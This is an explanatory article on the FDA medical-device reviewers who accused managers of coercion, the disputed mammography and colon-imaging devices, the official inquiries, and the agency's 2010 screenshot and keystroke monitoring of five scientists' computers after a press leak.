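# The FDA device-reviewer whistleblowers and the agency's monitoring of their email

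## The reviewers and their complaint to Congress and the Obama transition team

Starting in 2007, scientists who reviewed medical devices at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected that managers were overriding their safety concerns. They took the complaint to Congress in 2008 and to President-elect Barack Obama's transition team in January 2009. In 2010 and 2011 the agency, looking for the source of a press leak, secretly recorded the computer screens of five scientists and captured personal email and messages to Congress, lawyers and watchdogs. Congressional investigators condemned the monitoring, but a federal judge dismissed the scientists' lawsuit without ruling on its merits. In 2015 a federal whistleblower office told the president that claims about several of the disputed devices were unsubstantiated.

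### Reviewers, managers and the two routes to market

The scientists worked at the Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH), the part of the FDA that reviews medical devices, from hip implants to mammography machines. When a company applies to sell a device, a team of physicians and scientists at CDRH studies the company's data and recommends for or against approval. A manager, who is not bound by the recommendation, makes the final decision. In the best-known of these disputes, that manager was the director of the Office of Device Evaluation, the CDRH office whose letterhead the scientists used for their complaint.

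A manager may overrule a whole team but may not make a reviewer change the review. The scientists set out the rule in their letter to Congress: a manager who disagrees must record the disagreement, justify it scientifically and take personal responsibility for the outcome. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), a joint report by the staffs of Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Charles Grassley, reprints the letter. An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 10.70, requires this record, which matters because reviewers are supposed to see the manager's reasons in time to object. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2011), a watchdog group that took up the scientists' cause, argued that managers had apparently broken the regulation repeatedly.

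How much evidence a reviewer can ask for depends on the device's route to market. Under premarket approval (PMA), the stricter route, the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective. Under 510(k) clearance, the maker must show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold, called the predicate device. Orr's *Dissidents at F.D.A. Complain of Inquiry* reprints a January 2009 New York Times article by Gardiner Harris that gives an example of each. The maker of a new mercury thermometer can compare it with an old one and expect a quick review, while the maker of a new pacemaker must give the FDA extensive tests of that pacemaker.

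Most devices go through an abbreviated review. In 2007, 3,052 did, while 41 went through the most rigorous review, according to an earlier Harris article, which Orr reprinted as *In F.D.A. Files, Claims of Leniency and a Rush to Approve*. The FDA can also move a whole type of product from one kind of review to the other. It proposed doing this for digital mammography systems in 2006 and was still discussing it nearly four years later, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA takes its time with new FFDM rules*.

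Applications contain a lot of business information that would interest competitors. This is confidential commercial information, which FDA staff may not release without authorization. The agency told Issa in 2012 that even the existence of an application is often confidential, and that an employee who leaks confidential information can face criminal penalties.

The law on protected disclosures, by contrast, bars an agency from punishing an employee for reporting what he or she reasonably believes to be illegality, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if the employee turns out to be wrong. But it does not protect public disclosure of information that another law forbids releasing, and a review memo on a pending device can contain both evidence of a danger and a company's secrets. Reports to Congress have separate statutory protection.

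An employee who suffers reprisals must first go to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), the independent federal agency that receives whistleblower disclosures and investigates retaliation. If the OSC finds nothing wrong, the employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. A federal court has no jurisdiction until the employee has completed those steps, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains in *Hardy v. Hamburg*.

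### The complaint, 2007 to 2010

In 2007, reviewers inside CDRH began objecting to devices for detecting breast and colon cancer. They thought the devices had not been tested enough and said they feared reprisals for writing unfavorable reviews. *US Special Counsel Finds FDA Whistleblower's Device Approval Concerns Unsubstantiated* (Brennan, 2015) says the OSC eventually reported that the claims about the devices were unsubstantiated. According to POGO, managers repeatedly visited Gamal Akabani, a contract specialist in radiation-emitting devices, in 2007 and 2008 because they wanted his review memos changed. POGO says one manager asked about his family and then apparently let him know that his contract was secure as long as he agreed with management.

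On 31 May 2008 the scientists wrote to the FDA commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, who told William McConagha, his assistant commissioner for integrity and accountability, to investigate. The scientists gave McConagha emails, reviews and meeting minutes. They later wrote that he had called the evidence "compelling" and sufficient to justify disciplinary action. In September they presented their case to the director of CDRH, Daniel Schultz, with people from the commissioner's office present. Schultz made his own inquiry and concluded that the scientists needed to "move forward." No manager faced discipline, and the scientists said the reprisals continued, with bad performance evaluations and removals or threats of removal. They wrote to von Eschenbach again on 29 September.

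Two weeks later, they took their complaint to Congress in a five-page letter dated 14 October 2008 to Representative John Dingell, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The public copy has the names and devices blacked out. The reviewers accused managers up to Schultz of having "ordered, intimidated and coerced" experts into changing their reviews and conclusions. They also wrote that managers had made reviewers accept unsound methods and data from studies without proper informed consent, and had kept the reasons for decisions out of the official record.

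The scientists also wrote that managers defended weak evidence as regulatory "precedent", insisting that reviewers accept a method because the FDA had accepted it before, even after its flaw had come to light. They thought this was especially true of 510(k) clearance. Their complaint is partly about the law, because 510(k) clearance rests on comparison with an earlier device, which puts a reviewer who suspects that the earlier device was cleared on poor evidence in an awkward position. The scientists seem to have recognized this, because they asked Congress for action against the managers and also for new legislation to keep complex devices off the market until someone had evaluated them thoroughly in patients.

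Dingell and Representative Bart Stupak, who chaired the oversight subcommittee, opened an investigation on 17 November. They said they had "compelling evidence" for the coercion charge and gave the FDA until 1 December to brief them. The agency said only that it would answer the lawmakers directly, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *"Ordered, Intimidated And Coerced"?* (2008), reprinted from a device-industry newsletter. Three days after the investigation opened, Dingell lost his chairmanship to Henry Waxman.

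Phelps and Karst (2008) responded to the letter in *A Sign of the Times*, a post on a food-and-drug-law blog. They wondered whether the scientists understood scientific method better than the senior people at CDRH, and thought the public might never find out. They expected the affair to make managers defensive and reviews harder. Their doubt was reasonable at the time, because the scientists' own letter was the source for McConagha's favorable verdict, and in January he told the New York Times that he was still investigating.

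The letter of 7 January 2009 went to John Podesta, head of Obama's transition team, with copies to the incoming health secretary, the leader of Obama's FDA transition team and nine members of Congress. Its nine signers, who became known as the FDA Nine, went into more detail than in October. Medical Devices Today's *CDRH Staffers To Obama* (2009) reports that they listed nine "examples of wrongdoing" by the director of the Office of Device Evaluation, Donna-Bea Tillman, whom they identified by title. They said she had ordered reviewers to ignore FDA guidance, let manufacturers market unapproved devices and kept experts out of advisory meetings at manufacturers' suggestion. They named a product, a knee implant, only for the last of these charges. They also accused her and her subordinates of coercing staff over a mammography device that the FDA approved in April 2008. They wanted the next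 commissioner to seek the resignation of every current manager at the center and to break up Tillman's office.

The scientists' letter also cited an equal-employment case from the year before, according to MM+M (2009), a medical-marketing magazine. The letter said a judge had found that supervisors including Tillman "knew or should have known" of a hostile work environment at CDRH, and that Tillman had testified that she "did not want to get involved." The finding supports the scientists' account of the office but does not establish whether any device was unsafe. The FDA declined to answer the letter publicly but said it was working on the concerns, according to an Associated Press story that med-centric (2009) reposted in *FDA scientists complain to Obama of 'corruption'*.

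Six days later, on 13 January, Harris reported in the New York Times, drawing on internal emails and reviews, that an FDA official had overruled the reviewers and approved a breast-imaging device made by iCAD after a phone call from Christopher Shays, a Connecticut congressman. Shays said he had asked only for a decision, whichever way it went. iCAD's chief executive, Ken Ferry, said the company had done all the appropriate testing. McConagha, speaking for the FDA, said the commissioner's office was "extremely concerned about allegations like this" and that von Eschenbach had offered to meet the nine before leaving office that Friday.

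Ferry complained to the CDRH ombudsman the same day. He wrote that Harris had told him that "Scientific Officers of the FDA" had supplied the documents. The FDA now had both the scientists' complaint and the leak to look into, and the scientists feared that the leak would displace their complaint. On 26 January they wrote to Obama, who was now president, that FDA management might have ordered its criminal investigators to investigate them. Harris reported, in the article that Orr reprinted, that an FDA spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny this.

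The fear had some basis. On 13 March the acting commissioner, Frank Torti, emailed all staff that breaches of confidentiality could bring discipline or criminal liability, and Grassley objected that such a memo might frighten off whistleblowers. On 26 March McConagha, the official who had been examining the scientists' complaint, referred the iCAD leak to the Inspector General of the FDA's parent department, who declined to investigate. Canterbury (2014) gives these dates in *POGO's Angela Canterbury testifies on "Limitless Surveillance at the FDA"* and also records another letter from the scientists to Obama on 2 April.

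Between May and August 2009, Julian Nicholas, a gastroenterologist who had worked for the FDA on a series of six-month contracts, opposed approval of a second disputed device, a CT scanning product for the colon. Three months later he heard that there would be no money for his post. According to POGO, an internal FDA investigation found the non-renewal unjustified, and the agency offered him a new contract but withdrew the offer when he asked how the agency would protect him from further retaliation.

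On 28 March 2010 Harris reported on the dispute again in the New York Times. "Scores of internal agency documents," he wrote, showed managers trying to approve General Electric's application to use CT scans for colon cancer screening over the repeated objections of agency scientists. The application was still under review. He named and quoted Robert Smith, a CDRH medical officer, and Nicholas. GE Healthcare's lawyers complained in April, and within days the FDA was recording Smith's computer.

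### Who belonged to which group

The number of complainants varied, though press accounts and some official ones treat them as a single group of fixed size. Congressional staff counted eight scientists behind the October 2008 letter, while KFF Health News' *FDA Scientists Allege Coercion in Medical Device Approval Process, House Panel Investigates* reports "at least eight" and Harris counted nine behind the May letter. Nine people signed the January 2009 letter. The FDA says it monitored five people, and six sued.

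The court opinion names only four of the six plaintiffs as signers of the January letter: Smith, Paul Hardy, Ewa Czerska and Nancy Wersto. The FDA's 2012 letter to Issa adds that R. Lakshmi Vishnuvajjala, whom it monitored, had not signed, and the wording implies that the other four monitored scientists had. One of those four is a staff fellow whose name the published copy hides. Put together, the two documents give this:

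| Person | Signed the January 2009 letter | Monitored, by the FDA's account | Sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Smith | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Hardy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ewa Czerska | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nancy Wersto | Yes | No | Yes |
| R. Lakshmi Vishnuvajjala | No | Yes | Yes |
| Julian Nicholas | Not named as a signer | No | Yes |
| Unnamed staff fellow | Yes, by implication | Yes | No |
| Four other signers | Yes | No | No |

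Only three people appear in all three columns. The plaintiffs alleged that the surveillance covered all six of them and that the label "FDA 9" came from inside the agency. Even the joint staff report mixes up the groups. Its summary says that Smith and four colleagues, evidently the five under surveillance, took their concerns to the transition team, but the FDA letter in the report's appendix rules out Vishnuvajjala as a signer.

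### The managers' account

Jeffrey Shuren, who was director of CDRH by October 2009, described the office very differently to congressional investigators in November 2012. He called the work environment "toxic" and the radiological devices group "a hornet's nest." He described two camps, one made up of Smith and his supporters and the other of everybody else, including people who just wanted to keep out of the way. Some staff felt too intimidated to speak up and refused to talk to investigators when he asked them to.

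Shuren also said that reviews were being held up for reasons other than science. Reviewers, he said, would refuse to attend an internal meeting until they had an agenda, and then until they had seen every email between the managers and the company. He said Smith considered it retaliation when a manager without adequate expertise merely disagreed with a scientist. Two years before Smith's contract ended, managers had wanted to let it lapse, but the commissioner's office made them renew it.

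Shuren had reasons to see it this way, since he had not objected to the monitoring and was testifying while the scientists' lawsuit was pending. Still, his examples are specific, and the scientists might not have denied all of them. One example is the demand for emails. POGO alleged that Tillman had dealt privately with an iCAD vice-president during the mammography review and had not put the contacts on file at the time. A reviewer who believed that would want the correspondence before a meeting, while a manager with an application waiting would see another stalled review.

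## The disputed devices and whether the objections held up

Whether Smith's side was obstructing reviews or doing its job depends partly on whether its objections were sound. Each device has to be judged separately, and whether it worked is a different question from whether managers used the right review route and kept proper records. Of the three best-known disputes, only the one over General Electric's colon software was about 510(k) clearance. The two mammography products went through premarket approval, so those disputes were about how much proof was enough.

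### iCAD's software for reading mammograms

iCAD's SecondLook Digital was computer-aided detection software. It marked places on a mammogram that might be cancer so that the radiologist would look at them again. The disputed version worked with Fujifilm's computed radiography machines, according to AuntMinnie's *NY Times story focuses on CAD approval*. These machines capture the X-ray on a reusable plate instead of film.

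The reviewers complained that iCAD had "never tested the device by the intended users (i.e. radiologists)" under the conditions in which they would use it, according to internal documents quoted in *In F.D.A. Files, Claims of Leniency* (Harris, 2009). Software can be good at spotting tumors and still not help anyone, because a radiologist may follow up on its false marks or look less carefully when it marks nothing. An internal review listed the risks as missed cancers, unnecessary biopsies or surgery, and extra radiation.

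By POGO's account, between three and eight experts reviewed iCAD's data three times in 16 months and unanimously recommended against approval each time. Tillman agreed with them in September 2007, started to change her mind in December and approved the software the following April. POGO says she left little or no explanation on file and added a memo giving her reasons only after the approval. POGO also says iCAD had sent her new information, which she did not show the reviewers. She may therefore have had a scientific reason, but the reviewers had no chance to evaluate it.

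Researchers eventually did something close to what the reviewers had wanted. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms that US radiologists read with computer-aided detection software and 129,807 that they read without it. The radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screens either way, and the false-alarm rates were almost identical. The 107 radiologists who had worked both ways caught a significantly smaller share of cancers with the software.

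This was an observational study of the whole class of products, so it cannot show that iCAD's software for Fujifilm machines was useless, or that Tillman broke a rule. But it suggests that the reviewers were right not to assume a benefit. Today's AI readers use a different technology, which learns from large collections of mammograms instead of relying on hand-designed features. In the MASAI trial, which randomized about 106,000 Swedish women, AI-supported reading detected 29% more cancers than standard double reading (Hernström et al., 2025).

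### GE Healthcare's software for CT colonography

GE's software turned a CT scan of the colon into a three-dimensional picture, so a doctor could look for polyps without inserting a scope. The FDA accepted this for patients with a specific reason for the test, such as bleeding. GE wanted to market it for screening people with no symptoms. Doctors could already use it that way on their own initiative, but GE could not advertise that use and insurers often refused to pay for it. According to the New York Times article of 28 March 2010, GE told FDA managers that Medicare officials and private insurers were discussing whether to cover such screening.

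The medical objection was that a scan worth its radiation dose for a sick patient may not be worth it for millions of healthy people. Nicholas wrote that approval could expose Americans to unwarranted radiation and cause some abdominal cancers, and Smith agreed with him. According to AuntMinnie's *VC grilled in radiation hearings*, Nicholas repeatedly opposed clearance unless the label carried a warning. At a meeting in May 2009 a manager, Joshua Nipper, replied, "We don't need to be reinventing a big bugaboo about radiation." Nicholas testified at a public hearing the following March that he and other staff "were pressured to change their scientific opinion," according to Perrone (2010) in *Scientist*.

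Professional interest might explain some of this. Gastroenterologists, who often own the scopes, tended to favor ordinary colonoscopy, while radiologists, who often own the CT machines, tended to favor the scan. Nicholas was a gastroenterologist, but Smith was a former professor of radiology, so his objection went against his own specialty's interest.

The legal objection was separate, and an unnamed whistleblower later put it to the OSC. It went like this:

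1. A device qualifies for 510(k) clearance only if it has the same intended use as its predicate.
2. GE's predicate was a Viatronix product for "patient screening", which meant examining patients who already had symptoms.
3. Screening people without symptoms was therefore a new intended use.
4. So the 510(k) route was closed. GE needed premarket approval and had to show that screening healthy people did more good than harm.

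The FDA rejected the second step. Its commissioner reported that the agency had already cleared the Viatronix device for people without symptoms, so GE was asking for nothing new. Managers had argued much the same during the dispute, saying that past approvals for similar uses left them little choice.

The public records mostly support the FDA on this point. Viatronix's *510(K) Summary* (2004) gives the intended use as "patient screening for detection of colon cancers" and doesn't mention symptoms. But its main clinical evidence was a study of 1,233 adults without symptoms, who each had a scan and an ordinary colonoscopy on the same day. The scan identified 93.8% of the people with polyps of 10 mm or more, while colonoscopy identified 87.5%. GE may have cited a different version of the Viatronix product, but an earlier version was also cleared as a screening tool, according to AuntMinnie's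 *FDA clears Viatronix virtual colonoscopy product*.

Still, the managers seem to have found the matter difficult at the time. Alberto Gutierrez, deputy director of the responsible office, said in 2010 that the right course was far from clear, and GE's application was still pending in January 2011. The FDA later cleared the device.

The records also show why the reviewers distrusted predicates. Kroger's *510(k) Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2003) names a Viatronix product as a predicate for GE's earlier colon software, which the FDA cleared that year for "screening of a colon". A year later Viatronix listed an older GE product among its own five predicates. Each comparison may have been fair, but companies can keep comparing new devices to old ones for years without anyone asking whether screening healthy people is a good idea. In this case, an FDA office eventually reviewed the radiation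 risk and concluded that the "benefits outweighed the risks", according to MassDevice.

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, made the general criticism in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). Its committee concluded that 510(k) clearance mostly establishes similarity to an earlier device, or predicate, and cannot serve as a test of safety and effectiveness, partly because nobody had properly evaluated many of the original predicates. It recommended replacing the route, but the FDA kept it. The report supports the reviewers' view of 510(k) clearance, but it criticizes the law itself, and managers did not act illegally if they followed it.

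Expert medical opinion has moved toward GE's position. In 2008 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that rates screening tests, found the evidence for CT colonography insufficient, according to Becker's ASC's *FDA Panels Will Convene to Weigh Benefit, Safety of CT Colonography Screenings*. The reviewers' 2009 request for more data was in line with that finding. In 2013 experts at a joint meeting of two FDA advisory panels largely agreed that the scan was safe and effective in people without symptoms, according to FDAnews' *‘Virtual Colonoscopy’ a Good Tool for Low-Risk Patients, Panels Say* (2013). The task force now lists a scan every five years as one way to screen adults aged 45 to 75, and Medicare has covered it since January 2025.

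### Carestream's digital mammography system

Carestream's Kodak DirectView system took digital mammograms for screening and diagnosis. Paul Hardy, a biomedical engineer, led the team that reviewed it. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Seeks Quick Action to Protect Two Public Health and Safety Whistleblowers* (2011), a press release about the later action against Hardy, reports that the team found serious problems with the system's safety and effectiveness, and that Hardy's supervisor accused him of insubordination when he objected to what he thought were plans to approve it anyway. Hardy recorded his objections in the official file and told members of Congress. The FDA approved the system in late 2010.

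The scientific dispute was about microcalcifications, tiny deposits of calcium that can be the first visible sign of breast cancer. The whistleblower who went to the OSC said the data showed a trend suggesting the system was worse at detecting cancers of this kind, and that Carestream had failed to "empirically refute" it. Brennan reports that the FDA commissioner considered the data behind the supposed trend "highly subjective" and "of no clear clinical significance". A deputy director had brought in outside mammography experts, which the whistleblower saw as a way around the review team, though the commissioner thought it was responsible.

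Premarket approval puts the burden of proof on the maker, so a reviewer could reasonably say that Carestream had to resolve any unexplained warning sign. A manager could just as reasonably say that a weak signal in subjective readings is not a warning sign. Asking outside experts is a sensible way to settle the disagreement, provided the reviewers can respond to the experts.

Later evidence suggests the reviewers were right to question Carestream's system, which was a type of computed radiography, like Fujifilm's. *Digital Compared with Screen-Film Mammography* (Chiarelli et al., 2013) covered about 688,000 women screened for breast cancer in Ontario in 2008 and 2009. Computed radiography found 3.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.8 for film and 4.9 for direct digital machines. The study pooled several makers' machines and did not assign women to them at random, so it does not show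 that Carestream's system missed calcifications.

### Objections that held up better

Some lesser-known objections had clearer outcomes. In 2007 the FDA cleared a dialysis monitor made by Edwards over a reviewer's objection. The monitor sounded an alarm when a patient gained or lost too much fluid, but resetting it returned the count to zero, so a dangerous total could build up unnoticed. POGO says a recall followed in 2010, after the defect had led to serious injury and death.

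Another disputed device was ReGen's knee implant, which the FDA Nine named in January 2009. POGO cites the FDA's own September 2009 report as evidence of mishandling, and in October 2010 the agency announced that it should not have cleared the implant. The report and the announcement make it hard to dismiss the complaint as coming from people who could not accept being overruled, though they don't prove the reviewers right about mammography or colon scans.

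### The inquiries into the managers

On 3 December 2008, McConagha asked the Inspector General to investigate the managers. He listed seven categories of allegations, including ignored regulations and missing documentation, none of them directly criminal. According to POGO (2010), the FDA's principal deputy commissioner, Joshua Sharfstein, was involved in another request in May 2009 and told the scientists he wanted the inquiry to cover mismanagement and non-criminal retaliation.

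The investigation ran until December 2009. A February 2010 memorandum reported "no evidence of prohibited personnel practices; retaliation or violations of law" and closed the case. POGO objected that the investigators had looked only for crimes, and the Inspector General's office more or less admitted it. Its letter to Sharfstein called many of the issues "management decisions, administrative in nature, and outside the scope of the criminal investigation." Gerry Roy, who later took over the investigations office, told the Associated Press that the investigation was originally meant to look at criminal matters. POGO added that nobody had interviewed Nicholas, which makes the finding of no retaliation hard to believe.

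Roy's office reviewed the case again between August and October 2010. Shuren told his staff that it had found no retaliation and no "material violation of rules with respect to documenting significant decisions", according to ODT (2010). POGO's criticism of this inquiry is persuasive. The office relied on the old case file and apparently interviewed none of the scientists, although it did contact one who had left, and he referred the agent to his lawyer. If the first team had not looked for administrative wrongdoing, its file was unlikely to contain evidence of it.

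The OSC's October 2015 letter to Obama dealt with the devices more directly, but it covered only the GE and Carestream allegations and did not settle the iCAD dispute. The Special Counsel, Carolyn Lerner, wrote that the FDA's reports "did not substantiate" the claim that staff had acted improperly, and that the findings appeared reasonable. The headline on KFF Health News' *Watchdog Rejects Allegation Of Improper FDA Approval For Cancer Screening Devices* (2015) is stronger than her conclusion. Lerner's office had passed the allegations on for investigation without reviewing the devices itself, and the FDA was reporting on its own work when it addressed the scientific questions.

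The Inspector General also reported to Lerner that FDA and company materials were missing from the approval files, but did not decide whether the approvals were right. Several Carestream documents were missing or unsigned, according to FDAnews' *Special Counsel Clears FDA of Wrongs In Device-Related Whistleblower Case*. The commissioner called the errors minor and said they did not undermine the approval. That may be so, but incomplete records were one of the scientists' main complaints from the start, and they were at least partly right about them.

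### Procedures for disagreement after 2009

CDRH introduced a formal procedure for scientific disagreements in October 2009. A reviewer and manager first had to try to settle a disagreement informally. If they failed, a written statement of the dispute went to the center's ombudsman, who passed eligible cases to a manager not involved in the dispute. That manager had to file a decision with reasons, and anyone dissatisfied could appeal to the center director and then to the commissioner. *OIG Releases Report Regarding Scientific Disagreements at CDRH* (Newberger, 2012) describes these steps.

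The HHS Office of Inspector General examined the FDA's system for handling these disputes in *Scientific Disagreements Regarding Medical Device Regulatory Decisions*, published in June 2012. Investigators surveyed staff and reviewed the files of 36 disagreements from fiscal years 2008 to 2010, only three of which had gone through the new procedure. Five of the files contained no record of the disagreement. Only about a third of the disputes ended directly in a device's approval or clearance. Most concerned earlier questions, such as which predicate was suitable or whether the maker should supply more data. This is some evidence that managers were not constantly approving or clearing devices their scientists thought dangerous.

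Most survey respondents felt comfortable discussing disagreements, but about one in five worried that doing so with management could hurt their careers. Six reviewers reported pressure to change a review or leave a disagreement out of the record, according to MassDevice, and nearly half of the reviewers had received no training in the new procedure. Two respondents said that many colleagues would not answer because they doubted the survey was anonymous, so these figures may be too low.

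The current version, FDA's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) for Resolution of Internal Differences of Opinion*, dates from May 2024. A dissenter has ten days to file a memo, the ombudsman has ten days to accept or reject it, and the next manager up should generally decide within 45 days. The lead reviewer is now responsible for keeping a premarket file complete, which would have helped in 2008. But the FDA normally goes ahead with its decision while the dispute continues, unless a manager finds a significant risk to public health or sees no harm in waiting.

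The procedure also excludes allegations of misconduct and complaints about process, such as whether the right staff took part in a decision. The arguments over GE's intended use and Carestream's data would probably qualify today, but the complaint that Tillman dealt with iCAD without the reviewers' knowledge probably would not.

The FDA's Center for Tobacco Products has its own dispute process, and a later dispute there shows how such a system can fail. In 2019 a memo changed how the center's scientists assessed harmful ingredients in products whose makers claimed they were substantially equivalent to existing ones. A senior toxicologist told the OSC that the memo replaced objective, quantitative data with something closer to "eyeballing it", and that flaws in the dispute process had kept several scientists from raising the problem inside the agency. Tobacco Reporter's *OSC Letter Describes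 FDA's 'Public Failure'* recounts the case.

This time the FDA convened an independent panel of scientists instead of relying on its own judgment. The panel largely agreed with the toxicologist, and the agency adopted most of its six recommendations, including a new way to resolve disputes. The toxicologist got a much better result than the device reviewers did, but like them had to go outside the agency to get it. Lerner's successor, Henry Kerner, said the internal process had failed the scientists and therefore the public. The toxicologist welcomed the changes but thought FDA scientists would still need courage to challenge a system that "discourages dissenting voices."

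## How the FDA monitored five scientists' computers

The device reviewers had also gone to Congress, and CDRH suspected some of them of going to the press as well. On October 1, 2009, Shuren, then the center's acting director, and three colleagues gave a telephone interview to Alicia Mundy of the Wall Street Journal about a ring used to repair heart valves. Mundy surprised them by quoting from a reviewer's internal memo. Anyone at CDRH could open such a memo in the center's electronic filing system, so the IT staff tried to trace the leak that month by looking up who had opened this one.

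Four people had opened the memo. Robert Smith was the only one without a valid reason, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014), which calls him Scientist 1. That was a fair reason to suspect him, though any of the other three could also have leaked it. The CDRH ombudsman sent all four names to the Inspector General, and Shuren later could not recall whether anyone there had planned to look into it.

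### From GE's complaint to Smith's laptop

GE Healthcare's outside lawyers wrote to Shuren on 16 April 2010 about the New York Times article on the company's colon software. They said CDRH had no right to disclose even the existence of the application, and they asked for an internal investigation. Ruth McKee, CDRH's executive officer, received the letter on 21 April and gave Shuren a copy. He told her to find out how the center could identify the source and prevent further leaks. On 22 April a contractor remotely installed Spector, a commercial monitoring program, on Smith's FDA laptop.

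Shuren told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform at its February 2014 hearing that monitoring began within five days of the letter's arrival, which he took as evidence that the leak was the motive. Angela Canterbury of POGO answered that it had taken one day and she had never seen the federal government move so fast. The dates support Canterbury on how quickly managers decided. They also support Shuren on the motive, since the scientists had by then been complaining to Congress for about 18 months without anyone recording their screens.

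Nobody seems to have considered any method except monitoring in that one day. The HHS Office of Inspector General found no sign that anyone had consulted a lawyer beforehand. The FDA had a technical manual for computer forensics but no policy on when managers could monitor staff. That summer, after the monitoring had started, a government lawyer began drafting a memo on some of the legal questions but never finished it.

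Congressional investigators found no written authorization either, and the officials they interviewed disagreed about who had given the order. Shuren said that Lori Davis, the FDA's chief information officer, had authorized the monitoring and that he had not objected. Davis said McKee had asked whether her office could do it, and that she took the request as authorization. Joe Albaugh, the chief information security officer, called himself "a pass through."

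Shuren had given yet another account in a June 2010 letter, writing that the FDA's Office of Internal Affairs had authorized the monitoring. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform reprints the letter in its joint staff report. His account is hard to reconcile with the Inspector General's chronology, in which the FDA's criminal investigators heard about GE's allegations the day after the installation. The investigators advised sending the matter to the Inspector General because the suspect was already in a whistleblower dispute with CDRH.

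The managers had several reasons for choosing Smith. Of the two scientists the New York Times had quoted, only he still worked at the FDA. The October audit also pointed to him. Supervisors had complained that some reviewers were handing in work that was not their own, and managers suspected Smith of ghostwriting it.

McKee gave the contractor one page of instructions with two search terms, "colonography" and the letter K followed by a string of numbers, which is how the FDA labels 510(k) applications. She also listed six employees for whom Smith might have ghostwritten, including all four of the colleagues whose computers the FDA later monitored, so those four were under some suspicion from the beginning. At the hearing, Representative Jackie Speier said the search terms made some sense to her but the names looked like "the beginnings of a witch hunt."

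### What Spector and EnCase captured

Spector took a screenshot every five seconds and logged every keystroke. The FDA also collected the computers' email and network traffic. The second tool, EnCase, copied a computer's hard drive and any storage device plugged into it. The contractor first used it on Smith's laptop on 17 May 2010.

If a screenshot showed an email with an attachment that looked confidential, the contractor could use EnCase to find the attached file. EnCase could also recover deleted files. In at least one case the contractor reconstructed files that a scientist had deleted from a personal thumb drive before plugging it into an FDA computer.

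Spector's screenshots captured whatever was on the screen. When Smith opened a Gmail message on his laptop, they showed the message, and when he looked at his inbox, they also showed the senders and subject lines of other messages. The FDA could therefore see this email without having to break into the account. The search terms did not limit what was captured, because the contractor applied them afterwards, looking by hand through tens of thousands of stored screenshots. The terms were also fairly broad, since a device reviewer might have K-numbers on the screen for much of an ordinary working day.

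As a result, the FDA collected a great deal that had nothing to do with GE. The National Whistleblowers Center, an advocacy group, went through the captured files in 2012 and described them in a letter that the joint staff report reprints. It found:

- more than 4,000 pages of material for complaints to the OSC, including drafts
- emails between the scientists and their lawyers about those complaints and about settlement talks
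- correspondence with the staffs of Senator Grassley and Representative Chris Van Hollen
- messages from banks, including a credit card statement
- pictures of Smith editing a colleague's discrimination complaint, which the monitors had labeled as ghostwriting

The last item shows how poorly the ghostwriting search worked. In a screenshot, helping a colleague with a legal complaint can look the same as secretly writing that colleague's device review. The contractors had no training in recognizing protected material.

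The contractor put the selected material on encrypted drives and gave them to McKee. She passed them to Mary Pastel, a CDRH official who knew the devices well enough to recognize confidential information. McKee told congressional investigators that nobody had warned her against looking at messages to Congress, the OSC or lawyers, and that she "thought monitoring was fair game." At the hearing she said such messages were never the focus of the monitoring.

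The HHS Office of Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had used the scientists' passwords. Spector automatically recorded the passwords along with other keystrokes, but the contractor's employee who controlled the keystroke logs said nobody had ever asked to see them.

### The interim report and four more scientists

The FDA extended the monitoring to Paul Hardy on 24 May. On 3 June the two contractors running the operation, Joseph Hoofnagle and Christopher Newsom, sent Davis an interim report based on two weeks of screenshots from Smith's computer. They wrote that their findings so far appeared to support the allegations of both ghostwriting and contacts with the press.

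The contractors sorted people into four groups. The "primary" subjects were Smith, Hardy and a former CDRH employee, whom the contractors called "the point men." The "secondary" subjects were other FDA staff, including the three the agency would monitor next. The "ancillary" subjects were outsiders, including a member of Congress and congressional staff. Journalists made up the fourth group.

The contractors had found many Gmail exchanges with reporters, including some with Harris about phone calls and meetings. They also described what they took to be a plan to write a document attacking the FDA, give it to Van Hollen's office and leak it to the press on the congressman's letterhead. Under "possible future concerns," they listed Nicholas's application to return to CDRH and an email in which Hardy wrote that it was "time to pound them into dust."

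The Inspector General found no evidence that the FDA had set up the monitoring to capture messages to Congress, which is plausible given how Spector worked. But the contractors sorted the captured messages by correspondent and reported that members of Congress might be "serving as conduits to the press." Hoofnagle said no FDA official who saw the report objected. Shuren said that excluding Congress from the monitoring "just didn't dawn on me."

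On 30 June the FDA added Czerska, Vishnuvajjala and the unnamed staff fellow to the monitoring. McKee described this as a group decision and believed there had also been discussions above Shuren's level. She said Pastel was part of the group, but Pastel denied it and said she did not know whose computers the FDA was monitoring.

### Where the accounts conflict

The joint staff report repeatedly calls the monitoring "real-time surveillance", while the HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that Spector could show only stored screenshots. Much of this disagreement is probably about what "real-time" means. Spector recorded activity as it happened, and officials including Shuren used the term to distinguish this from a search of old files. There is no good evidence that anyone watched a scientist's screen live.

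Whether the FDA could have searched past email instead matters more, because GE had complained about a leak that had already happened. Davis said she had expected such a search. McKee said she understood it to be technically impossible. Newsom testified that his firm could have searched old email on the FDA's servers but, as far as he knew, had not done so for Smith or Nicholas. He said he did not know why. His supervisor told the Inspector General that people who leak usually use personal webmail, which leaves few traces on a computer.

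Both contractors could be right, because one was talking about FDA email and the other about services such as Gmail. A search of the servers might have found nothing, but it would have been less intrusive and would have addressed the actual complaint. The choice looks stranger given Shuren's June letter, which said that looking into past leaks would require examining Smith's computer and that a formal investigation would make this easier, although the contractor had already copied the computer's hard drive six weeks before.

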